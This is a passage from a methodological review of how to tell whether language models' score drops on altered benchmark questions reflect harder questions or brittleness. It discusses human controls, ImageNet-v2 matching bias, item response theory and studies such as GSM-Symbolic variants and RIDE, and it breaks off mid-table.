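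Shrestha and colleagues also found that the right logic was usually within the models' reach. They took up to 48 random samples per question from four of the smaller models and counted a question as solved if any sample had the right logic. With one sample, Gemma 2 2B's rate fell from 74% at level 1 to 59% at level 6. With 48 samples, it was 92% at level 1 and 94% at level 6. But this measure hides large differences in reliability, because a model with only a 10% chance of reasoning correctly on each attempt would succeed at least once in 48 attempts more than 99% of the time. The models could usually still find the right logic when the numbers were larger, but a user who asked only once would have seen more mistakes.

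Shrestha and colleagues took the sums that models had got wrong inside word problems at levels 1 and 2 and gave them to the models alone. Most models then got most of them right. Some improvement was inevitable, because the researchers retested only sums that the models had missed. Even so, a model's accuracy on isolated arithmetic may overstate its accuracy in the middle of a solution. The same caution applies to comprehension checks and to the near-perfect scores on simple sums that Mirzadeh and colleagues cited to defend their number ranges.

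GPT-4o and o3-mini, the strongest models in the study, were the only ones whose logical errors did not increase overall. o3-mini still produced longer answers as the numbers grew, from an average of 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6. Some of that growth is unavoidable because longer numbers take more tokens to write, but Shrestha and colleagues suggest the model may also have treated problems with larger numbers as harder.

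## Measuring difficulty with people

Controls based on digits, steps or length assume that the researcher knows what makes a question hard. Researchers can avoid this assumption by testing people on both the original and the perturbed questions. If people do equally well on both but a model does worse on the perturbed ones, the changes have probably not made the questions harder in general, and the model's drop needs another explanation. If people also do worse, difficulty probably explains part of the drop.

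### Four human measures

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of people who solve each version. Lewis and Mitchell used it for their letter strings, and it was also used to compare GSM1k, a set of newly written maths questions, with GSM8K. Each person should answer a mix of original and perturbed items, so that differences between people affect both sets equally. But nobody should see both versions of the same question, because solving one helps with the other.

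Comparing the difficulty of two sets of questions takes far fewer people than matching them question by question. Suppose people solve about 85% of the questions, and 100 people each answer ten original and ten perturbed questions. With 1,000 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the researcher could just detect a real difference of three or four points. The standard error of a single question's solve rate is about 11 points with ten people and 6 points with 40.

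Accuracy stops being informative when nearly everyone succeeds. An alteration that cuts a ten-year-old's chance of solving a question from 80% to 60% might cut an undergraduate's from 99% to about 97%. The two losses are equal on the log-odds scale, but a small study would miss the undergraduate's. Testing children avoids this ceiling, but the results show what is hard for children, which may differ from what is hard for adults.

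Solving time can still rise when accuracy is at its ceiling. It also shows smaller differences in difficulty, because each answer gives a duration instead of only right or wrong. People can answer faster by accepting more errors, however, so a hurried group may look as if it found the questions easy. Longer questions also take longer to read, even if they are no harder to solve.

Difficulty ratings take the least effort to collect, since a few teachers or annotators can rate hundreds of questions. Adding raters averages out their disagreements but not the mistakes they share. MATH-Perturb, for instance, includes some "hard" modifications, written by annotators, that models solved after failing the easier versions.

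Label agreement is the share of people who choose the official answer. It suits tasks that call for judgement, such as naming the object in a photograph, but precise scores require dozens of people per item. Low agreement can mean an item is hard, but also that it is ambiguous or that the official answer is wrong.

All four measures depend on who takes part. Students, paid online workers and a researcher's colleagues may differ from the people the test was written for.

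### Forty-four ways to change a question

Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, measured difficulty by combining accuracy, time and ratings. They altered five GSM8K questions and five programming tasks from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, in 44 ways. GPT-4 drafted the changes and PhD students corrected them, producing 216 maths questions and 219 coding questions.

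Some of the changes are slight, such as a new story or a different order of facts. Others change the task by requiring the solver to work in binary or notice that the question contradicts itself. In one original question, a merchant chooses between $5,000 of jewellery, expected to rise in value by 2.5%, and $8,000 of gadgets, expected to rise by 1.2%. The better choice earns $125. One alteration replaces 2.5% with x%. The answer is then $96 if x is below 1.92 and 50x dollars if it is above, so the solver has to consider two cases.

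All the models tested are now old. On the altered maths questions, o1-preview scored 86.7%, GPT-4o 83.8% and GPT-4 74.2%, compared with about 95% for each on GSM8K as a whole. The weakest, MetaMath-70B, scored 21.3%, compared with 82.3% on GSM8K.

To find out whether the questions had become harder, Hong and colleagues had three undergraduates solve them on paper without calculators. The students also judged that 11 of the 44 types of change added solution steps and 10 required deeper reasoning.

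| Type of change | Human accuracy (%) | Extra time people needed (%) | Average model accuracy (%) | Models' drop from the originals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More steps | 95.2 | 178 | 32.0 | 44.0 |
| Same number of steps | 98.4 | 39 | 44.4 | 31.6 |
| Deeper reasoning | 97.3 | 113 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| Same depth | 97.7 | 62 | 42.1 | 33.9 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that added complexity has only a minor effect and that most of the drop may come from a lack of robustness. In the text, they report drops of 11.6 points from extra steps and 3.9 from extra depth, while their table implies 12.4 and 3.7. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. Across all 44 types, the models lost about 35 points. Because only a quarter of the types added steps, the extra steps explain about 3 of those points.

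Under this argument, a question with as many steps as the original is equally difficult, but people took 39% longer to answer such questions. Students took 140% longer on one type, which required finding an unknown value, although they rated it equal to the original in steps and depth. Human accuracy can't show these differences because people scored close to 100% on almost every type.

Grouping Hong and colleagues' figures by human solving time instead of rated steps gives approximately the following results.

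| Time people needed compared with the original | Number of types | Human accuracy (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer | 14 | 98 | 55 |
| 20% to 60% longer | 10 | 97 | 38 |
| At least twice as long | 20 | 97 | 33 |

The models did worse on the types that took people longer. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 22 points, nearly twice the gap that the step ratings produced. Difficulty therefore explains more of the drop than Hong and colleagues estimated.

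Difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The models also did worse after some changes that didn't make the questions harder for people. They averaged 76% on the originals, but scored 50% when the story was new and 52% when the facts came in a different order. The students solved every question with these changes and took no longer than before. These are the clearest signs of brittleness in the study, but they seem to come from the weaker models, since GPT-4o solved all 20 questions in the group that includes these two changes and o1-preview solved 19. The human comparison probably leaves out the strongest models, because its average model accuracy, 41.2%, is well below that of the seven models in the main results.

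The human evidence is also thin. Accuracy on individual types is almost always 100%, 93%, 87% or 80%, which is what we would see if three students each answered five questions per type. Even 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%. If each student answered every question, they also saw more than 40 versions of the same five problems, and this practice, which the models did not have, would have made the later versions easier. The data support the claim that some 2024 models failed after harmless changes, but they do not show that brittleness was the main cause of failure, because 30 of the 44 types also took people longer and several of the others changed the task.

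### When people find the altered version easier

A human control can also strengthen the case for brittleness. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, altered problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One kind involves people working together. An invented example shows the change:

> Original: Three workers pack 3 boxes in 30 minutes. How long do 6 workers need to pack 6 boxes?
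>
> Altered: Three friends walking together cover 3 km in 30 minutes. How long do 6 friends walking together need to cover 6 km?

The answer to the original is 30 minutes, because twice as many workers do twice as much work. The answer to the altered version is 60 minutes, because extra friends don't make the walk any faster. The wording is similar, but the altered problem is simpler.

On Ma and colleagues' problems of this kind, Claude 3 fell from 62.0% to 22.0%, GPT-4 from 94.0% to 33.3% and Gemini 1.5 from 94.7% to 19.3%. People found the altered problems easier. Difficulty for people therefore cannot explain the drop, and correcting for it would make the drop larger. Suppose Claude 3 would have scored 70% on unfamiliar problems as easy as the altered ones. Its 40-point drop would then split as follows:

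62 − 22 = (62 − 70) + (70 − 22)

40 = −8 + 48

The part of the drop attributed to difficulty is negative, and the residual drop is 48 points. This may be because the models kept using the original method, since 52.8% of their wrong answers used it and included the number of people in the calculation.

Two other alterations support the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues turned problems about a virus that doubles every day into problems about one that grows by a fixed number. The five models' average accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, while people improved. The researchers also turned problems in which two prices add up to a total into problems about two routes that share a stretch of road, which the solver must count only once. People's accuracy fell by 14%, so this change made the problems harder, but the models' average fell from 99.1% to 1.5%.

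The human sample was only five researchers from Ma and colleagues' own laboratory. Each answered a different fifth of the problems, so only one person attempted each problem. They are probably better at maths than most people, and the instruction to write out their reasoning may have made them more careful. The comparison is good evidence about the direction of the effect, because a few human errors could not account for drops of 40 to 75 points, but it doesn't reliably show how much easier the altered problems are.

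Ma and colleagues use the same people to support a weaker claim about changing only the numbers. In one original problem, infections double daily and reach a whole city in 6 days, and the solver must find when half the city was infected, which is one day earlier, on day 5. In an altered version, infections triple daily and the solver must find when 1/27 of the city was infected. This requires noticing that 27 is 3 × 3 × 3 and going back three days. With two numbers changed in this way, the models' average fell from 86.8% to 68.5%. Human accuracy did not fall significantly, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate drop.

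The five models are now old, and so is o1-preview, which Ma and colleagues tested later. Changing the numbers had no significant effect on o1-preview, but it averaged 10.0% on the problems whose underlying principle had changed. In 82.5% of its wrong answers, it treated the altered problem as the original and gave the original's answer.

### "None of the other answers"

Some studies have no human control, even though their changes to the questions plausibly make them harder for people. In a 2025 study of medical multiple-choice questions, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", and scores fell for the language models tested, which newer ones have since replaced. The medical facts in the question stay the same, so a solver who can work out the answer should be able to reject the remaining options. A drop could therefore mean the models had been recognising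 familiar answers.

But the alteration also removes a legitimate source of marks. Suppose a solver, either a medical student or a model, knows the answer to 60% of the questions. On the other 40%, the solver picks the most plausible option and is right half the time, scoring 80% overall. Once the correct option is gone, every remaining option is wrong. If the solver still picks the most plausible one, the score falls to 60%. This 20-point drop comes from incomplete knowledge, and a person with the same knowledge and habits would lose the same 20 points.

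Exam studies have generally found that a "none of the above" option makes questions somewhat harder for people. The effect is probably largest when it is the correct answer, because the solver then has to rule out every alternative instead of recognising the right one. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, so if the best treatment is no longer among the options, the second best may be a defensible answer. Expert reviewers can remove such questions, but their review doesn't show how often doctors would answer the rest correctly.

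The missing control is to give medical students or doctors a mix of original and altered questions and compare their drop in score with the models'. A further set of questions could keep the correct option and replace a wrong one with "none of the other answers". A model that avoids the phrase would do well on that set and badly on the altered questions, while a model confused by it might do worse on both. Without the human results, a modest drop in a model's score is weak evidence of brittleness. A drop of 30 or 40 points would be harder to explain by difficulty alone, but how much harder depends on how far people's scores fall.

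### Matching on a noisy human score

Even when researchers collect human data, chance errors in the data can leave two sets unequal after careful matching. The best-documented case predates the language models discussed here and involves ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image-recognition systems. Its makers gathered candidate pictures with search engines and asked paid online workers to select those that matched a given label, such as "goldfish". They kept the pictures that a convincing majority selected.

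By 2019, researchers worried that systems had become too closely adapted to the ImageNet test pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure with pictures from Flickr. They needed the new pictures to be as easy to recognise as the old ones, so they matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who select a picture as correctly labelled. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of their ten new goldfish pictures from that range.

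Selection frequency is a reasonable measure of difficulty. People find pictures with a high selection frequency easy to identify, and Recht and colleagues found that it strongly affects models' accuracy too. After the matching, accuracy on the new pictures was still 11 to 14 points lower. The drop seemed to show that the models could not handle small differences between two collections of ordinary photographs.

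Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. About ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured frequency could differ considerably from the true one, the share of all such workers who would select it. The paper explains the consequence with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. A researcher flips every coin ten times and keeps the pile B coins that landed heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. The kept coins now have the same record as the pile A coins, but they are still fair and would land heads about half the time if flipped again.

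The same thing happened with the pictures. The ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality check, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. A Flickr picture that scored 0.75 was more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a poorer picture with a lucky score. Matching the scores therefore matched good pictures with slightly worse ones, even though the measurement errors were unbiased.

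Engstrom and colleagues quantify the effect in a simplified model. It assumes that the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α + 1 and β for the original pictures and α and β for the pool. If n workers judge each picture, the true frequencies of the matched set are a mixture of the two:

share that looks like the originals = n / (n + α + β)

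share that looks like the unfiltered pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

With α = β = 2, the originals have an average true frequency of 0.60 and the pool 0.50. If ten workers judge each picture, the matched set's average is weighted 10/14 (71%) toward the originals and 29% toward the pool, which gives 0.57. With 40 workers it is 0.59, and it approaches 0.60 as the number of workers grows without limit.

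To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, reversing the order in the 2019 measurements, where the new pictures had seemed slightly better, at 73% against 71%. Both averages were higher in the new measurement, probably because it used more reliable workers. The 2019 data could not show the problem because the same judgements were used both to select the new pictures and to confirm that they matched. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with fewer workers. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points with ten workers to 14 with five, as the explanation predicts.

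They then estimated what the drop would be if the two sets had the same true frequencies, using three increasingly thorough corrections.

| Correction | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 |
| Reweight the new pictures by the 40 workers' scores | 5.7 |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 |
| Fit a statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 |

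By the last method, differences in selection frequency therefore account for about 8.1 of the 11.7 points, leaving 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. This estimate depends on the form of the statistical model, although changing the number of parameters made little difference. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some workers select more pictures than others, which their correction ignores, and that the original pictures had passed two rounds of screening, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. Both could explain more of the drop, so the remaining 3.6 points are not necessarily brittleness.

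If altered test questions are harder on average than the originals, and researchers keep only those that ten people solved as often as the originals, some of the kept questions will be harder than their solve rates suggest, because those ten people happened to do well on them. The remedy is to choose the questions with one group of people and use a second group to check that the two sets are equally difficult.

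### Viewing time

Selection frequency measures whether people agree with a label when they have unlimited viewing time. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) limited the time in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* They showed a picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, covered it with a pattern to stop further processing, and had the viewer pick the object from a list of 50. They measured a picture's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers recognise it.

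This design avoids the ceiling, because people who recognise nearly everything in 10 seconds make many mistakes in 50 milliseconds. It also limits how much people can trade speed for accuracy, since the researcher fixes the viewing time. An earlier study, *How hard can it be?* (2017), instead let people work at their own pace and recorded how long they took to decide whether an object was present in each of 11,540 pictures. These times are easier to collect, but they also depend on how cautious each person is.

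Measuring difficulty by viewing time requires many people. Mayo and colleagues collected 200,382 judgements on 4,771 pictures from 2,647 online workers, with 42 viewers per picture but only seven at each duration. Seven is few for deciding whether a picture passes at a given duration. If 40% of all people would recognise a picture at some duration, there is a 29% chance that at least four of seven viewers will, so the picture would pass at a duration that is too short. Accuracy also depends on where people view the pictures. At 17 milliseconds, laboratory viewers were only about half as accurate as online viewers, probably because many home monitors show a picture for longer than intended. At 10 seconds, laboratory viewers were nearly perfect and online viewers were about 10 points worse, perhaps because of distractions.

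Half the pictures came from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes. Image-recognition systems do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two sets had very similar distributions of difficulty for people. So this gap, unlike most of the ImageNet-v2 drop, doesn't seem to come from pictures that are harder for people. The match is incomplete, though, because Mayo and colleagues cropped every picture around the object, which removed clutter that might make one set harder than the other.

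They also found that nearly 90% of the benchmarks' scores came from pictures that are easy for people, and that the systems' accuracy fell steeply on harder ones. A researcher could measure the difficulty of word problems in a similar way, by giving people different time limits, although reading speed would affect the results.

### Asking models how hard a question is for people

Because human testing is expensive, researchers have tried asking language models to estimate how difficult a question is for people. The Brazilian study mentioned earlier, *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026), used questions from the ENEM, the national secondary-school exam. The exam authority had already calculated each question's difficulty from the answers of large numbers of students. Ten models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each question from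 1 to 10 under up to eight prompts. Newer models have since replaced them.

The ratings put the questions in only roughly the right order. Under each model's best prompt, the rank correlation with the official difficulty ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. Across all models and prompts, the highest correlation in a single subject was about 0.45, in maths. On average, o3 underestimated difficulty by about 3 points, GPT-4o by 1.8 and most of the others by about 1. Always guessing the average difficulty gave a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any model did under its best prompt (1.40 to 2.25).

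Some of the error may arise because the models rated a slightly different exam from the one the students took. Brant and colleagues translated the questions into English and replaced pictures, which 38% of the questions contained, with written descriptions that sometimes had mistakes. In maths, students found questions with pictures easier than those without, but the models rated the two kinds about equally difficult.

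A correlation of 0.37 is too low for matching individual questions. If it behaves like an ordinary correlation, the ratings account for about 14% of the variation in difficulty, and questions with the same rating would still vary in difficulty almost as much as questions across the whole exam. Matching altered questions to originals on these ratings would repeat the ImageNet-v2 mistake with a much noisier measure.

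The tendency to rate questions as too easy matters less. Adding a constant to a model's ratings removes most of that error, and the error would cancel out in a comparison of two versions of a question if it were the same for both. Researchers need to know whether a model rates a question as harder when an alteration makes it harder. They cannot test this with the ENEM data, which contain no pairs of original and altered questions.

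Brant and colleagues tested whether four of the models adjusted their ratings for different groups of people by naming one of seven countries in the prompt. The ratings changed only slightly, and the changes varied by model and subject. A researcher who needs to know how hard a question is for a particular group, such as ten-year-olds or doctors, still has to test members of that group.

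## Placing original and altered items on one difficulty scale

A human solve rate depends on both the solvers' ability and the item's difficulty. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from exam research, separates the two. It uses the right and wrong answers of many solvers to estimate each solver's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale. With the original and altered items on that scale, a researcher can predict how a model would score on the altered items if only their difficulty had changed, and compare that prediction with the model's actual score.

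### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the solver's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The difference θ − b is the log-odds of a correct answer, measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the solver has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and the original items have a difficulty of 0. The formula predicts a score of 73.1%. The altered items have a difficulty of 0.5, so the prediction for them is 62.2%. The model actually scores 55%. The log-odds of 55% are 0.2 and the predicted log-odds were 0.5, so about 0.3 logits remain unexplained. In percentage points:

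73.1 − 55 = (73.1 − 62.2) + (62.2 − 55)

18.1 = 10.9 + 7.2

Difficulty accounts for 10.9 points, and the residual drop is 7.2.

Logits also make it easier to compare models of different strength, because percentages understate drops in accuracy for models that score close to 0% or 100%.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which describes how sharply an item separates strong solvers from weak ones:

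P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If the original items have a discrimination of 1 and the altered items 1.5, and all have a difficulty of 0, a solver with an ability of 1 improves from 73.1% to 81.8%. A solver with an ability of −1 falls from 26.9% to 18.2%. A researcher who used the Rasch model might call the weaker solver brittle, although the altered items' higher discrimination caused both changes.

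### From a panel's answers to a perturbation term

First, a panel of solvers, which can be people or models, answers the items. The researcher then calibrates by finding the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most likely. The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Software therefore fixes a zero, for instance by setting the average difficulty to 0. If a researcher calibrated the original and altered items separately in this way, both sets would have an average difficulty of 0, even if the altered items were much harder.

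Anchor items, which appear unchanged in both tests, link the two scales. Suppose the anchors' average difficulty is 0.1 on the original test's scale and −0.4 on the altered test's scale. Since they are the same questions, the altered test's scale must be 0.5 lower than the original's, so the researcher adds 0.5 to every difficulty on it.

If the original items have already been calibrated, the researcher can instead keep the panel's abilities fixed and estimate only the difficulty of each new item. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for rewritten benchmark questions. In an invented example, three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each attempt an altered question 20 times. The Rasch model predicts 30 correct answers out of 60 if the question's difficulty is 0, and about 24 if it is 0.5. If the models give 24 correct answers,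 the question's estimated difficulty is about 0.5.

Next, the researcher freezes the item difficulties and estimates the tested model's ability from the anchors alone. If the estimate also used the altered items, the model's low score on them would pull it down and hide part of the drop. In the example above, with equal numbers of original and altered items, the estimated ability would fall from 1 to about 0.84, and the unexplained gap would shrink from 0.3 logits to 0.14.

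The anchors should also be unfamiliar to the model. If recalling the anchors raised the model's estimated ability from 1 to 1.3, its predicted score on the altered items would rise to 69.0%, and the unexplained gap would double to 0.6 logits.

Finally, the researcher adds a term for the perturbation and tests whether it differs from zero:

log-odds = θ − b + δ × altered

"Altered" is 1 for altered items and 0 for the others, so δ is −0.3 in the example. This is a test for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when solvers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering the same item correctly. Exam designers use such tests to find questions that are unfair to one group of candidates. Here the groups are the panel and the tested model, and a negative δ means the model does worse on altered items than panel members of the same ability.

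Długosz and colleagues ran a closely related regression on GSM-Symbolic, but they fitted it to one language model at a time, so it cannot show whether other solvers also found the variants harder.

Freezing a parameter treats its estimate as exact, which makes δ look more certain than it is. With 400 altered items, the standard error of δ is about 0.10 if the ability is exactly right, so a δ of −0.3 looks like a clear result. If the ability is estimated from 400 anchors, the standard error rises to about 0.15, and −0.3 is only two standard errors from zero. Errors in the difficulties increase the standard error further. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, had the same problem when searching for traces of benchmark contamination in models' internal activations. One p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty of the baseline that the method subtracts.

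### When the whole panel is brittle

The DIF term compares a model with the panel, so it cannot detect a weakness that the whole panel shares. Suppose an alteration does not make the items harder for a solver with the skill, but every model in the panel loses 0.5 logits because the phrasing is unfamiliar. The calibration then gives the altered items a difficulty of 0.5, counting all of the brittleness as difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 scores 62.2%, as predicted, so δ is zero.

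If only half the panel is brittle, the altered items get a difficulty of about 0.25. The brittle models have a δ of about −0.25 and the robust ones about +0.25. Calibrating on the tested models themselves can thus show which models are more brittle than average, but not whether the average model is brittle.

Contamination causes a similar error: if most of the panel has memorised the original items, they look easier than they are, and the altered items look harder by comparison. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, warn that a fitted difficulty can also reflect how familiar a task is, how strictly it is scored and even whether it is impossible.

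Item difficulties must be estimated from something other than the models under test, or the comparison is circular. Human calibration does this directly, but it requires many participants and measures what is hard for people, which may not be what is hard for models.

A cheaper way to measure difficulty is to use a panel of models that cannot have seen the benchmark. Braun's method scores each benchmark question by how strongly the model's activations suggest it is familiar, and one could estimate contamination by comparing the model's accuracy on the most and least familiar-looking quarters. But easy questions are often short and formulaic, and more likely to recur online, so the accuracy gap could come from difficulty. Braun therefore proposes to measure each question's difficulty as the share of reference models that answer it correctly, using only models that predate the benchmark or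 have verified clean training data. The researcher then resamples the two quarters until their difficulties match, and reports the gap before and after matching along with the list of reference models. An IRT difficulty estimated from the same panel would also work.

The same panel could calibrate the original and altered items in a perturbation test. This would remove the effect of contamination from the difficulty estimates, but not the effect of brittleness, because older models may share that weakness. Older models are also often less capable, and if every panel member fails an item, the results don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them.

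Researchers can also use difficulty labels that people assigned before anyone tested a model, such as a contest problem's level or experts' estimates of how long a task will take. These labels are usually coarse, but models' failures cannot influence them.

### Outside labels and frozen abilities

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines outside labels with frozen abilities to test whether newer models have improved more on hard tasks than their general progress would predict. The logic is the same as in a perturbation test, but with unaltered hard tasks in place of altered questions.

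They began with data from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Experts had estimated how long each task would take a person. The table shows how fast success rates rose before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, and what a Rasch model with steadily rising ability predicts for the later period. The AI models in these data date from 2019 to 2025 and are now old.

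| Time the task takes a person | Rise before (points per year) | Rise after (points per year) | Rise after, predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

A Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduces most of the apparent shift in progress from short tasks to long ones. A gain of one logit raises a success rate of 50% to 73% but a rate of 95% only to 98%, so success rates always rise fastest on tasks of middling difficulty for the models of the time. Only the longest tasks clearly improved faster than the Rasch model predicted. Comparing percentage-point drops between weak and strong models in a perturbation study can mislead in the same way.

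To isolate the extra gain on hard tasks, Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems from human contests. They used results for 66 models, now mostly old, on 1,055 problems, which the benchmark labels as easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and froze it. On the hard problems they then fitted:

log-odds = α × θ + c + δ × newer

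Here c is a separate baseline for each problem, "newer" is 1 for models released since September 2024, and α is the discrimination of the hard problems relative to the rest. They could not estimate α and δ together, because the two trade off against each other and the sign of δ changed with the starting values of the computation. They fixed α at several values instead:

| Assumed discrimination, α | Extra gain of newer models on hard problems, δ (logits) |
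|---|---|
| 0.55 | +1.35 |
| 0.83 | +0.74 |
| 1.00 | +0.40 |
| about 1.22 | 0 |

A higher α means that greater ability accounts for more of the newer models' success and δ accounts for less. The researchers' best estimate of α is 0.83, but they report the result for 1.00 to be cautious. A gain of 0.40 logits raises the success rate on hard problems from about 18% to 25%.

The estimate also depends on the choice of anchors. Before a small correction for bias, it was +0.45 with easy and medium problems as anchors, +0.72 with easy problems alone and +0.32 with medium ones alone. It fell to +0.15 when Meng and colleagues left out OpenAI's models. When they treated each developer's models as one group, the margin of error included zero.

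The researchers found a similar result when they compared older and newer models of similar ability, a check that does not rely on the logistic formula. They planted a known effect in simulated data and recovered it. They also re-estimated the abilities in every round of their bootstrap so that the uncertainty in δ would include errors in the frozen values. A perturbation study with only one set of anchors and one assumed discrimination value would leave out most of this uncertainty.

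### Public and private items with fixed parameters

GIM, a benchmark of 820 original problems, uses the two-parameter model to check for contamination. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, published 615 of its problems and kept 205 private. A language model acting as judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of that score depend on the item and the solver in the usual way, plus a term γ for the judge's leniency:

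log-odds of the score = a(θ − b) + γ

The γ term matters because the five judges differed by up to 8.2 percentage points in how generously they scored. If a study used different judges for the original and altered items, such a difference could look like a perturbation drop.

Patel and colleagues calibrated all the items together on 53 configurations, most of which paired a language model with a setting for how long it reasons. They froze the item parameters and estimated each configuration's ability twice, once from the public items and once from the private items. For the 47 configurations they report, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.97. The median gap between them was about 0.13 logits, and about one gap in 20 was larger than 0.45 logits. Newer models have since replaced those they tested.

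No model did systematically better on the public items, but contamination was hardly possible because all 820 problems were private until the evaluation. The gaps are therefore more useful as a measure of noise. They show that two sets of items from one source, on one scale, can give abilities that differ by a few tenths of a logit without any alteration or leak. The worked example's scale is not identical to this one, but its 0.3 logits would not stand out against gaps of this size.

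The frozen parameters will be more useful for future models, which may have trained on the public problems. The calibration predates publication, so this training cannot change the problems' difficulties, and a model's extra success will appear as a gap between its two abilities. Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. If they recalibrated on later models that had all seen the public problems, those problems would look easier and the gap would disappear.

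The method also treats truncated or empty answers as missing instead of wrong. This is sensible when a server fails, but it could hide a real effect in a perturbation study if altered items make a model reason for longer and reach its output limit.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

A program that could predict an item's difficulty from its text would give researchers a measure that does not depend on the tested models' answers to that item. Krsteski and Meyer tried this on 17 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools, in coding, mathematics, web navigation and other work. They took the observed difficulty of 5,230 tasks from a Rasch model fitted to the results of 497 agents. Their predictor used features such as the length of the description and how uncertain several language models were about each next word in a written analysis of the task.

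Predicted and observed difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 on a benchmark it had not seen. The correlation for length alone was about 0.1. Matching items on predictions this weak would leave most of the difference in difficulty, as with the ratings that language models gave to Brazilian exam questions. The predictor also learned from difficulties based on models' answers, so it may have inherited some of the weaknesses those models share.

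A large gap between predicted and observed difficulty can still identify items worth reading. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that a task much harder than predicted may be impossible or badly scored, and one much easier may be familiar to the models. In a perturbation study, an original item would be a natural candidate for contamination if it were easier than predicted but its altered version were not.

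They also show that AUC, a popular measure of accuracy, can make poor difficulty estimates look good. AUC is the chance that a successful attempt gets a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. On their data, the fitted difficulties gave an AUC of 0.937, but assigning the same difficulty to every task still gave 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task.

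### Raising difficulty on purpose

*RIDE*, the 2025 study that made 70 competition problems harder, built an IRT scale but did not use it to separate difficulty from brittleness. The study gave 2,000 hard maths questions to 35 language models, whose accuracy ranged from 13% for Mistral-7B to 95% for QwQ-32B. It then added 400 simulated solvers based on the real answers and fitted a Rasch model. The Rasch model predicted held-out answers with an AUC of 0.913, but solvers so unequal would produce a high AUC even with poor difficulty estimates.

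A newly rewritten question has no IRT difficulty because nobody has answered it yet. The researchers therefore trained a small network, the ranker, to predict from the text which of two questions is harder. It reached an AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. They then trained Qwen3-8B to rewrite questions, rewarding it when the ranker rated the new version harder and when GPT-5-mini marked its answer correct. The trained model rewrote 40 problems from AMC-23 and 30 from AIME-24, two American competitions. GPT-5 removed faulty rewrites, and people checked the remaining answers. GPT-5 was also one of the tested models, so its measured drop may be understated if it rejected valid problems that it could not solve.

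The headline result is an average drop of 21.73% relative to the original score. The published scores of the 23 models in the results, all now old, fell by an average of about 9 percentage points. The relative figure gives great weight to weak models. Llama-4-Scout went from 9 correct answers to 1 on the 30 AIME problems, a relative drop of 89%, while GPT-5 went from 28 to 26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on either set.

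*RIDE* treats the drop in score as a measure of robustness, but many of the rewrites add solution steps or constraints, which would lower a robust solver's score too.

The researchers anticipate this objection and separate the rewrites that changed only the surface of a problem. They assume these are no harder for people, and report that the models still did worse on them, by similar amounts at three levels of difficulty. The last column of the table shows their results converted to logits.

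| Level of the original | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80.0 | 68.6 | 11.4 | 0.61 |
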